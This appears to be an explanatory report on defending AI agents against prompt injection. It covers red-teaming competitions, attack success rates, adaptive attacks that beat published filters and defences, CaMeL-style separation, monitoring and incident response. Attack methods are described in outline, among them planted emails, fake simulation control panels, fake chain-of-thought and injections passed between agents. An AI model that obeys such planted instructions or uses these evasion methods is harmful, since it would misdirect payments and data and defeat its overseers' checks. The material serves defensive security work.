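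The model is long out of date, so neither figure describes the agents companies use now. But both results came from the same model, so a company that relied on the benchmark alone would have underestimated the success rate by a factor of seven. Adaptive attacks are designed with knowledge of the defence they face, and researchers have used them to get past published defences as well as models.

### What 25 attempts do

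CAISI also measured how repeated attempts affect an attack's success rate. It chose five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to copying the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt at each task to 80% with 25.

The usual formula for repeated attempts predicts a much larger rise. If k independent attempts each succeed with probability p, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 0.57 and k is 25, the chance that every attempt fails is less than one in a billion, so the formula predicts almost certain success, compared with the 80% that CAISI measured.

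The prediction fails because 57% is an average over tasks of very different difficulty. Suppose, for illustration, that the five tasks had success rates of 95%, 95%, 65%, 30% and 0%, which also average 57%. The formula works for each task separately. After 25 attempts, attacks on the first four tasks would almost certainly have succeeded at least once, even at a rate of 30% (1 − 0.7^25 ≈ 99.99%). The fifth would still be at zero, because repetition doesn't help an attack that can't work. The average would then be 80%, as CAISI found. The actual rates may have been different, but CAISI did find large differences between tasks.

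The gap also grows with the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for strong attacks from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts, which is fairly close, but 99% for 100, which is far too high. By then the attacks have already succeeded in most of the easy scenarios, and the remaining ones are mostly hard.

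A company that wants to know what a persistent attacker could do to its invoice assistant therefore needs a success rate for each attack, because an average across them will mislead it. CAISI also recommends separate rates because some attacks do more harm than others. For example, getting the agent to run a malicious program often worked and could give an attacker control of the user's computer.

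### A competition with almost 2,000 attackers

Gray Swan runs a public platform where anyone can attack AI systems for prizes, and it also sells automated testing tools. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, it held the AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge, with UK AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the sponsors. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents running on 22 models, and that more than 62,000 succeeded.

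The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with an agent, simulated tools, a set of rules and a violation for participants to cause. In one, an agent in a medical office must never show a patient somebody else's records. In another, a shopping agent's instructions say that its user is 14, and participants try to get it to buy a gun. The organisers hid the models' names. An AI system judged the results first, and experts from the UK and US institutes could settle appeals. Participants had little reason to appeal when an attack was accepted, so appeals were more likely to catch wrongly rejected attacks than wrongly accepted ones.

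Participants could type attacks into the chat or plant them in data that the agent would read. Planted attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, and direct ones 5.7%. For forbidden actions, the category closest to a fraudulent payment, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. All these rates are higher than the roughly 3.4% obtained by dividing 62,000 successes by 1.8 million attempts. Zou and colleagues calculate rates per user session, and a participant could send many messages in one session, which probably explains part of the difference.

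The reported 100% success rate means that every model eventually committed every kind of violation that participants tried to get from it, not that every attempt succeeded. If the attempts had been spread evenly, each pairing of a model with a scenario would have received about 1,900.

After the competition, Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, including two that had not taken part. A single attack per scenario produced violations in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. Between 10 and 100 attacks were enough to break most agents in nearly all scenarios. All of these attacks had already worked on at least one model, so an attacker starting from scratch would need more attempts.

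### Attacks that the user doesn't see

The employee who asks the invoice assistant to pay a bill reads its final message and may never open the trace. Gray Swan took this into account in its second competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, held in late 2025. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final message gave no sign of it. In one scenario, a marketing email leads an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

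Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe the results. The table compares the two competitions.

| | Agent Red Teaming Challenge | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Date | March–April 2025 | Late 2025 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
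| Successes | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

The second competition used newer models, allowed only planted attacks and usually required concealment, so the similar success rates don't mean that agents had made no progress.

Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the two main rounds, participants found at least one working attack on Gemini in all 37 scenarios, but on Opus in only 13. For every model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of working attacks.

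In most scenarios, software checked whether the agent had made the forbidden tool call, and a judge model scored only the final message.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on what a single message can achieve. Participants saw the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew which tool call they had to provoke, whereas a dishonest supplier would have to guess both. The organisers also asked developers to switch off any filters they normally put around their models. But "upper bound" seems too strong, because the rates count every failed attempt, including those by beginners, and a skilled attacker with the same information could do much better than the average participant.

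### Attacks that work on several models

Zou and colleagues took attacks that had worked on one model and tried them on the others. Attacks that worked on resistant models tended to work on less resistant ones too, and models from the same developer had similar weaknesses. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou puts the share of attacks that transfer to other models at 15% to 50%.

Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the second competition on all 13 models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus. Attackers therefore can't expect what they practise on a weak free model to work on the strongest ones, but a company that uses a weaker model is exposed to attacks that people developed for much harder targets.

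In the rerun, the researchers tried each attack only once per model, and many attacks failed even on the model they had originally beaten. The rate for any single pair of models is therefore uncertain, but the overall pattern is strong and appeared in both competitions.

The similarity within families affects the invoice company because it has two agents. If both run on the same model, wording in an email that manipulates the invoice assistant may also work on the records agent. The records agent is then a weaker check on the invoice assistant than it appears.

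Paying for a more capable model does not reliably solve this. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with models' scores on a test of difficult science questions and found only a weak link, which could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on that test, but attacks succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that security comparisons can help customers choose a model, because a model's general ability is a poor guide to its security.

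### What the system cards of 2026 report

Gray Swan has repeated the indirect-injection competition. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Developers use attacks from these competitions to test new models, and publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a release.

The next table gives the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over scenarios. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's figures, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains the other figures.

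| Model | Anthropic's card, July 2026 | OpenAI's card, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | – |

Astra's 8.5% can't be compared directly with Opus 5's 2.0% because the developers used different sets of attacks. OpenAI's set contained 1,810 attacks, while Anthropic's contained 1,130 in 28 scenarios, according to TechFeed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which appears in both columns, has a different rate in each. The improvement within each column is still large, with Astra's rate less than a third of Sol's and Opus 5's less than half of Opus 4.8's.

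Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on a single attempt. The repetition formula predicts a success rate of about 3% over 15 attempts, and Anthropic measured 2.0%. At such low rates the formula is reasonably accurate for a small number of attempts, but the results for Opus 4.5 suggest that it will greatly overestimate the success rate over hundreds.

The kind of work an agent does can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even with 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The company's invoice assistant reads emails and calls tools, so the company should look for results from agents that do the same and ignore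 a perfect score in coding.

Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 scenarios for agents that use a web browser. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* calls the result a big deal. It is a very good result, but if each scenario counts as one independent run, the rule of three allows an attack success rate as high as about 2.3%.

A more serious limitation is that these benchmarks consist of attacks people wrote for earlier models, so they are closer to the AgentDojo attacks that worked 11% of the time than to the new ones that worked 81% of the time. Gray Swan also gives developers data from attacks on their own models to help improve them, and a new model may have been trained on similar attacks. The cards are good evidence that the newest models resist known attacks much better, but weaker evidence about what a skilled person would find in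 a week of attacking Opus 5 or Astra.

Developers and testers replace benchmarks that have become too easy. According to TechFeed, the benchmark in Anthropic's card replaced the one from the 2025 competition, which Claude models had nearly mastered. OpenAI has retired two of its tests for the same reason. In a newer internal test, an automated attacker tries to redirect the agent with planted instructions. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23% for Sol. If every attempt had the same 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 3% of the time, compared with 8.5% for the attacks from Gray Swan's competitions. The scenarios differ, so the comparison is only tentative evidence that human attackers still find weaknesses the automated one misses.

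Reporting has improved. In a spring 2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that OpenAI had published a single score for GPT-5.5 and Google no prompt-injection results for its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI's September card includes results for 1, 10 and 15 attempts. However, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that such percentages describe attempts in a test environment, not the probability of a breach at a customer.

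### What a crowd can't test

A crowd's main advantage over a couple of hired testers is that it is more likely to include the few people who find something new. Dziemian and colleagues found that a single participant had written 63 nearly identical attacks that presented the agent's surroundings as a simulation and included a fake control panel. These attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

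Participants also keep trying, partly because they face no penalty for failing. Nobody blocks a participant who has sent a hundred strange messages, whereas at the invoice company the mail filter might block the sender or the clerk might notice. Participants also had to keep the attack out of the agent's final message, but they didn't have to make the planted text look innocent to a person who read it. A supplier's email about a simulated control panel would look very odd to the clerk. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agents, describes a trade-off in which instructions that blend into ordinary task material are harder to notice but often weaker.

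The stakes in these competitions are lower than in a real attack. Prize money averaged about $86 per participant in each competition, although the best participants earned more. Someone who finds a way to steal from thousands of companies has good reason to keep it private. Competitors may therefore miss some of the most valuable attacks, and their overall success rate includes far more casual attempts than a company would face from professional thieves.

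Above all, participants attack scenarios simulated by the organisers, so they could not have found the flaws that the invoice company's own testers found in its supplier register and alerts. Gray Swan has begun to address part of this gap with a three-week contest in which participants attack the harnesses of products already in use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* calls it the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge so far, but Reflection, the company behind Beam, co-sponsors the contest.

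Gray Swan has published the software for its second competition, so the invoice company's red team could adapt a scenario to supplier emails and write its own attacks. Gray Swan has also published 95 attacks that succeeded against Qwen but failed on every closed commercial model in the competition. If the company's assistant runs on one of those closed models and resists all 95, the company has learned almost nothing, because Gray Swan chose attacks that those models had already resisted.

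## The defender's work: which controls hold against attackers who adapt

A company that buys its model from a developer can't fix the model when an attack gets past it. Its blue team instead works on the software, permissions and people around the model, and that work falls into four groups.

| Group | What the blue team must be able to do | At the invoice company |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting | Restrict what the agent can do, whatever the model outputs | The payment system refuses accounts missing from the supplier register |
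| Filtering | Block hostile text on its way into or out of the model | A filter checks supplier emails for planted instructions |
| Detecting | Find misuse in the traces and tell somebody who can act | The clerk gets an alert when an email leads to a request for a new bank account |
| Responding | Stop the agent, withdraw its access and repair the damage | The clerk suspends payments, and the administrator removes false notes |

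Filters are popular because a company can put one in front of a model without changing anything else. But researchers who adapted their attacks to four such filters got past all of them.

### Twelve defences that looked strong

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences, some against jailbreaks and the others against prompt injection. Most had reported attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

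| Type of defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Extra wording marks which text to trust, repeats the user's request or warns against harm | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: above 95%; RPO: 96–98% |
| Training | Developers train the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers: 100%; StruQ: every case tested; MetaSecAlign: 96% |
| Filtering | A separate model flags hostile text | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: above 90%; PIGuard: 71% |
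| Secret knowledge | A hidden check looks for signs that the text has changed the model's task | Data Sentinel: every case tested; MELON: 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

The team used four kinds of attacker. The first was a program that used the model's internal calculations to work out which changes to a text would help the attack. The second was a language model that learned by trial and error, rewarded for getting closer to its goal. The third was a language model that repeatedly rewrote the most promising earlier attempts. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people competing for $20,000 in prizes.

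The rewriting program succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, and the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. This compares one program with the combined results of many people, so it doesn't mean that a typical participant did better than the program.

The original tests were misleading because they used fixed lists of attacks, a problem CAISI's testers had already found with AgentDojo. Such lists are short, and developers often design defences using similar examples. AgentDojo's standard attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, while the new attacks reached 96% in the same setting.

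Attacks that resemble ordinary business messages are also hard to filter, and many of the texts that got through read like routine company rules. A filter strict enough to catch them would block legitimate messages too, and Nasr and colleagues found that the filters already raised more false alarms than the other defences.

The attackers in these tests had plenty of computing power, could try repeatedly, and in some tests saw how confident the filter was in each decision. A dishonest supplier who emails the invoice assistant sees only its replies, so the success rates are a poor forecast of how many forged invoices would get through. But if the supplier can obtain the same filter, he can practise on his own copy until he finds an attack that works.

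The rates can't be used to rank the defences either, because the team used different benchmarks and chose the attack it thought most likely to work against each defence.

Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having, because they are easy to install and they stop some unsophisticated attacks. A company that wants to know what its filter adds should tell its red team exactly how the filter works and give the team time to adapt. If the team fails, the company learns only that this team couldn't break the filter in that time.

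### A planner that never reads the email

The alternative is to accept that the model may be fooled and limit the consequences. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026), security engineers have spent decades separating instructions from data at every layer of a computer system, while a language model processes both as one stream. CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) restores that separation outside the model.

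*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's design. Suppose the invoice assistant runs on CaMeL, and an employee asks it to pay the paper supplier's latest invoice if it matches the order.

1. A planning model receives the employee's request and a description of the tools. It sees no emails. It writes a short program that fetches the supplier's latest email, extracts the order number and the amount, looks up the order, and requests payment to the account in the supplier register if the amounts match.
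2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the email as a variable and never shows it to the planning model.
3. A second model, the quarantined model, reads the email and returns the order number and the amount. It has no access to tools.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its origin. The amount carries the label "from a supplier's email", and so does anything the program calculates from it.
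5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's policies. One policy could be that the account number in a payment must come from the supplier register.

The planted paragraph about a new bank account can't add a payment to the agent's plan, because the model that chose the steps never reads it. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this control-flow integrity, which means the agent can take only the steps in a plan made from trusted information.

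But an attacker can still influence the values that the program uses. If the planning model had written a program that takes the account number from the email, the paragraph could lead the quarantined model to return the attacker's account, and the program would pay it while still following the plan. The policy in step 5 would block that payment, so for the invoice company the policy is at least as important as the separation of the two models.

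### What CaMeL costs

The planning model has to account for every case in advance because it can't revise the program after seeing a result. If the email contains two orders and the program expects one, the task may fail. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 defences, found that most of them can't support tasks in which the right action depends on what the agent reads. An employee's request that the assistant "do whatever the supplier needs" is one such task.

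Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, in which a main agent gives work to four specialised ones. CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. In a separate test based on AgentDojo, it cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%.

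Results varied widely between the models in that average. Without CaMeL, attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded 36.1% of the time, while none of the 949 attacks on GPT-5.5 did. Against these attacks, a company using GPT-5.5 would gain no measurable security from CaMeL, and its agent would probably complete fewer tasks. However, the attacks came from a fixed list, the kind of test that made the twelve defences look strong, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating the zero as evidence of general resistance.

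The same objection applies to the 0.2%. CaMeL's design is a better reason to trust it, because the planning model never receives the email and so can't be influenced by its wording. This argument assumes that the interpreter works correctly, but it doesn't depend on which attacks were tested.

CaMeL's drawbacks are much greater with weaker models. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested it on 15 freely available models, most of them small. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, 17 of them against a single model. But the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 59.4% to 24.9%, and the agents processed more than three times as much text. With one model, 68% of runs failed to produce a program that the interpreter could run.

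Policies reduce CaMeL's performance further, but the figures from Peters-Gill and colleagues don't show this because they ran it without any. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks it completed. Garby and colleagues propose a rival system, as do Xu and colleagues, so both have a reason to emphasise CaMeL's weaknesses. Five of CaMeL's designers, who have the opposite incentive, co-wrote *The Attacker Moves Second*, which tested attacks on twelve defences but not on CaMeL.

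Xu and colleagues also tested three defences in which the agent's own model writes the rules, such as a list of permitted actions, and software enforces them. Between 214 and 676 attacks succeeded against each, because the software enforced bad rules. Their own system, CapLite, derives its rules from the tool descriptions. It allows an action only if the user's request states whom and what the action affects, and otherwise asks the user to confirm. No attack succeeded against CapLite, but it completed only 28.1% of ordinary tasks. For the invoice assistant, it would ask the employee to confirm the 740 euros, since her request didn't mention an amount.

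The invoice assistant does nearly the same thing every time, so the company doesn't need a model to write a new program for each request. A developer could write the program once and use a model only to read the invoices. This would give the company most of CaMeL's protection without the failed programs, though the assistant could no longer handle requests the developer hadn't foreseen.

### Where the separation breaks down

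CaMeL trusts the user's request completely. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, point out that an attacker can exploit this trust by deceiving the user. If an employee pastes a supplier's email into her request and an attacker has planted a paragraph in that email, the planning model reads the paragraph as part of her instructions.

The same thing can happen between agents without anyone pasting anything. Suppose the invoice assistant and the records agent both run on CaMeL. The assistant's program copies part of the supplier's email into a message to the records agent, which treats the message as its user's request. The email text has become a trusted instruction, even though each agent followed its own rules.

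Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents running on CaMeL. The user asked the agents to summarize job applicants for a colleague. An instruction planted in the applicant database reached the messaging agent, which also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. In their larger test, every attack that got past CaMeL worked this way.

The remedy splits each message between agents into instructions and sealed data. The interpreter keeps tool results out of the instructions, and the receiving agent's planning model can't read the sealed data. With this split in place, no attack succeeded, but the share of tasks completed fell by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

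Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because the planning model can't see the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had the planning model write long programs with a branch for each situation it could foresee, such as a cookie pop-up. The resulting agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models without this protection. An attacker could also display a fake cookie pop-up to make the agent follow a branch already in the program. For an agent with ordinary tools, a policy could check where a value came from, but a click has no fixed meaning to check.

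### Simpler limits that were missing

Many companies could improve their agents a good deal before considering anything as elaborate as CaMeL. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* covers six months of agent testing by the company's AI Red Team, on systems from coding tools to always-on digital assistants. When an agent was exploitable, the testers usually found the same four failures.

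The most common problem was that too many people could use the agent. Several agents held the login details of individual employees but answered anyone on the internal network, and the testers could often collect those details and use them elsewhere.

The second failure was a tool that could run any command on the computer. NVIDIA considers this the most damaging risk in an agent that an attacker can reach. Restricting the agent to a list of approved commands or having a model review each command gave limited protection, because many ordinary programming tasks also require running code from elsewhere.

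Third, nothing restricted the agents' outgoing network connections, so an attacker could send data out or connect directly to the machine. Fourth, passwords and keys were stored where the agents could read them. Even when the network was closed, the testers sometimes got an agent to reveal these secrets in the chat.

The usual defence was an instruction telling the model to avoid dangerous behaviour, sometimes with a second model checking the first. The testers reliably got past both, for example by claiming to be administrators. NVIDIA therefore recommends fixed controls outside the model as the first line of defence:

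- Let only named users reach the agent, and give it no more access than the person using it has.
- Avoid tools that run commands, or isolate them and allow only the commands the work requires.
- Block all outgoing connections except those on a short list.
- Keep secrets in a separate store, and give the agent short-lived access that covers one task.

NVIDIA's testers found agents that ignored unauthorised users significantly harder to test. Where the network was closed, they had to do everything through the agent, which took longer and often meant restarting after it began to refuse. NVIDIA doesn't report how many agents it tested or how often each control stopped an attack.

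These controls would take the invoice company a few days to set up. The assistant needs connections to the mail server, the accounts database, the payment system and the records agent, and the network can block all others. The harness can hold the payment login and add it to approved requests, so it never reaches the model. These controls would not stop a payment to a false account in the register, because that payment uses only permitted connections and a valid login. The company still needs its rule about the register and the clerk's confirmation.

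### What an investigator needs from a trace

Suppose a supplier complains in June that the company never paid its March invoice. The payment records show a transfer of 740 euros to an unfamiliar account. The investigator needs more than a list of tool calls to find out why. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* (Goli, 2026), an opinion piece by an engineer at the bank Capital One, sets out what the records should contain. The table applies those requirements to the missing payment.

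| The trace records | What the investigator learns |
|---|---|
| The agent's own identity, its owner and who approved it | The invoice assistant made the request, and no employee or other agent was using its login |
| The permissions in force at the time | In March the assistant could pay up to 1,000 euros without approval |
| The decision to allow the action, with the version of the rule and any human approval | The payment system compared the account with the register and found a match |
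| Everything the agent read first, with its source and time, and whether it entered memory | The account number came from a register entry that was two days old |
| Links between the original task, the tool calls, messages between agents and the final action | The register entry leads back to the records agent, the assistant's message and a supplier's email |

The last two rows matter most here. Without them, the investigator would know that the payment followed the rules, but she couldn't trace the false account to the email or tell which other suppliers the email had affected.

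Goli wants a separate layer of software to make and record each authorisation decision, instead of leaving it to the model's reasoning. The model's explanation may still give investigators a lead, but it comes from a system that somebody may have manipulated. The company should also record the versions of the model, instructions and tools, or the red team won't be able to rebuild the agent that made the mistake.

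Agents from different suppliers record these things in different ways, so their traces are hard to combine. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* is an attempt to agree on one method. OWASP announced in September 2026 that the standard's developers had donated it to its GenAI Security Project. NHIMG, which writes about the identities of machines and software, describes three layers in the standard. The first places hooks, which are points where outside software can step in, at events such as a tool call or a change to memory. The second sends records of these events to companies' existing monitoring systems. The third keeps a current inventory of the agent's models, tools and memory stores.

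A closely related OWASP project, OWASP's *Agent Observability Standard*, gives examples of hooks that let a program refuse or change a tool call before it happens. The same program can refuse to store a note, which would be useful against memory poisoning. (Microsoft has a separate project with the same initials, the Microsoft Agent Control Specification.)

A hook only provides a place for a check, so a company still has to write a good rule. The standard calls the program that makes the decision a "guardian agent". If that program is a language model that judges text, attackers can try to mislead it too. The standard is also new. A copy of its code repository, *Agent Control Standard*, labels version 0.1 a public preview and postpones an agent that supports refusing and changing actions until version 3.

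### A thousand false alerts a day

Good traces don't help if nobody can find the attacks in them. Suppose a large company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, and 10 of them are hostile. The company's monitoring software flags 95% of hostile actions and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones.

The software then raises 9 or 10 true alerts a day (10 × 0.95 = 9.5) and about 1,000 false ones (99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000). Fewer than 1 in 100 alerts concerns an attack, although the software classifies 99% of actions correctly. False alerts outnumber true ones because there are 9,999 legitimate actions for every hostile one.

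If each alert takes five minutes to check, the day's alerts take about 84 hours. An employee who spends seven hours a day checking alerts can check 84 alerts, so the company would need 12 people on duty every day, including weekends.

If it has two, they can check 168 alerts, about a sixth of the total. If they choose at random, they will find one or two of the ten attacks, so the company's real detection rate is about 16%, whatever rate the vendor advertises. They will also see roughly a hundred false alerts for every true one and may start closing them without looking, as the operators of GAO's weapon system came to ignore an alarm that was always red.

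Hiring more people is an expensive solution. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 99% would hardly help, since it would add one true alert every two or three days. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would leave about 110 alerts a day, which two people can check.

The company could also monitor fewer actions. Suppose only 2,000 of the daily actions move money or change a supplier's record, and every attack has to include one of them. With the same software, the company would get about 20 false alerts and 9 or 10 true ones, which one person could check in two and a half hours. Limiting what agents can do makes it easier to monitor fewer actions, because fewer kinds of action could do serious harm. But this monitoring would miss an attacker who only wanted to read confidential records.

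The 95% is probably optimistic as well. If the vendor measured it on known attacks, an attacker who adapts to the software may evade it much more often. If only one of the ten hostile actions set off an alert, the staff would still have to check 1,000 false alerts each day to find one real one.

The invoice company would have less checking to do. If its agents take 300 actions a day, the same software would raise about three false alerts, which the clerk could check in 15 minutes. But if an attack comes once a month, she will check about 90 false alerts for each real one, so the company should occasionally test whether she still reads them.

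### Stopping an agent and cleaning up

Once the clerk recognises an attack, the company's losses depend on how quickly somebody can act. In the company's first exercise, two more payments went out after the clerk spotted the fraud, because only the administrator could suspend the assistant.

Stopping the assistant's program doesn't cancel payments already in the queue or prevent anyone who has copied the login from using it. Goli recommends a tested procedure for halting the agent, revoking its credentials and cancelling queued actions. The clerk should suspend the payment login first, so that the payment system can refuse requests whatever the assistant is doing. This is much easier if each agent has its own login, as Microsoft recommends, because suspending a shared login would stop both agents.

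Some actions can wait until somebody checks them. *Kairos* (2026), a proposal for enforcing rules at the boundary between an agent and other systems, criticises an earlier defence because it couldn't hold or reverse actions. The invoice company could hold the first payment to any changed account for a day. Suppliers would hardly notice, and a clerk who read an alert three hours after it arrived could still stop the payment.

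Cleaning the memory takes longer. The administrator should first copy the trace, the notes and the register, because deleting a false note also destroys evidence. He can then restore the notes from a copy made before the hostile email arrived, which is quick but loses every legitimate note since then. If the trace records what the assistant had read before it wrote each note, he can instead remove only the notes written after the email entered a session. Some of those will be harmless, but removing them all is safer.

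He also has to trace the email's effects beyond the notes, for example into the supplier register, where the red team's attack on the two agents had put a false account. Before the company restores the payment login, the red team should send the original attack to a cleaned copy of the system, then submit a legitimate invoice in a new session and check where the money goes.

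## The joint loop at AI developers: attack, retrain, retest

Unlike the invoice company, an AI developer can retrain the model itself on the attacks that worked, a method called adversarial training. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both described how they do this. Their attackers and defenders share what they find, as in the joint part of a bank's exercise, and the work runs in a loop:

1. Find an attack that works.
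2. Diagnose why it worked.
3. Change the model, the system around it, or both.
4. Retest with the old attack and with new ones.
5. Keep the attack as a regression test for later versions.

The dishonest supplier's attack, an invented surcharge of 15%, worked for at least three reasons. The model accepted a stranger's claim, the harness stored it without any check, and nothing outside the model compared the payment with the order. Each suggests a different repair. A team that skipped the diagnosis might just block emails containing the word "surcharge", and the supplier would then get around the block by writing "fuel supplement" instead.

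The regression test is the part of the joint work that remains after the teams move on. For an agent, it should specify the text of the attack, the starting state (the mailbox, the notes and the register), the user's request, a software check for the forbidden action, the number of runs, and how many successful attacks are acceptable. It should also check that the agent finished its legitimate task, because an agent that does nothing would otherwise pass.

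### OpenAI's attacker and its simulator

ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with an agent that views pages, clicks and types for its user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the work behind a security update OpenAI made that December, after its automated red team found a new class of prompt injections.

The attacker is a language model that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and becomes more likely to use the ones that are rewarded. OpenAI chose this method partly because harmful tasks such as sending money take many steps, and it may not be clear until the end whether an attack has succeeded.

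Before the attacker settles on an attack, it can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on the draft and returns a full trace of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can use the trace to work out why a draft failed, which it couldn't learn from a success-or-failure result alone. It then revises the draft and tries again. For example, if the trace showed that the agent had read a planted email but thought it irrelevant, the attacker could rewrite the email to look relevant. OpenAI doesn't show users the agent's reasoning, so its own attacker has an advantage over outsiders.

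In OpenAI's published example, the attacker planted an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While doing this, the agent found the email, sent the resignation, and never wrote the reply. OpenAI also reports that the attacker led the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and that some of the attacker's strategies had not appeared in human red teaming or in outside reports.

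OpenAI used the findings to train a new version of the agent's model, giving priority to attacks that still worked, and released it to all Atlas users. It also used the traces to look for ways to improve monitoring, the safety instructions in the model's context, and other safeguards. If OpenAI sees criminals using a new technique, it can imitate the technique and put it through the same loop.

A regression test for the resignation attack would check whether the agent sent the letter and whether it wrote the out-of-office reply. OpenAI published no results from such a test. It also didn't publish attack success rates from before and after the update, the number of attacks or distinct attack classes, the time from discovery to repair, or the number of legitimate tasks the new model refused. Outsiders therefore know what steps OpenAI took but can't tell how much they helped.

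OpenAI considers prompt injection unlikely ever to be fully solved, and it still advises Atlas users to give the agent specific tasks and, where possible, keep it logged out of websites.

### GPT-Red and the numbers that followed

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), published in July, describes a newer attacker model trained alongside a varied group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward for causing a failure, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and completing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. Wallace (2026), in *GPT-Red*, calls this the largest documented safety training run for a language model. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

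An early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of attack that OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought". These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, but succeed less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reports that the training did not affect the model's general abilities and that it tested for unnecessary refusals.

GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, but GPT-Red helped train the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that about 3.8% of "stronger" injections still succeed. Sol also did much worse against the indirect attacks that people wrote in Gray Swan's competitions, although those results aren't directly comparable.

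OpenAI also compared GPT-Red with human red teamers in a copy of Gray Swan's indirect-injection competition. GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the humans. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include how many attempts each side made, which can greatly affect success rates.

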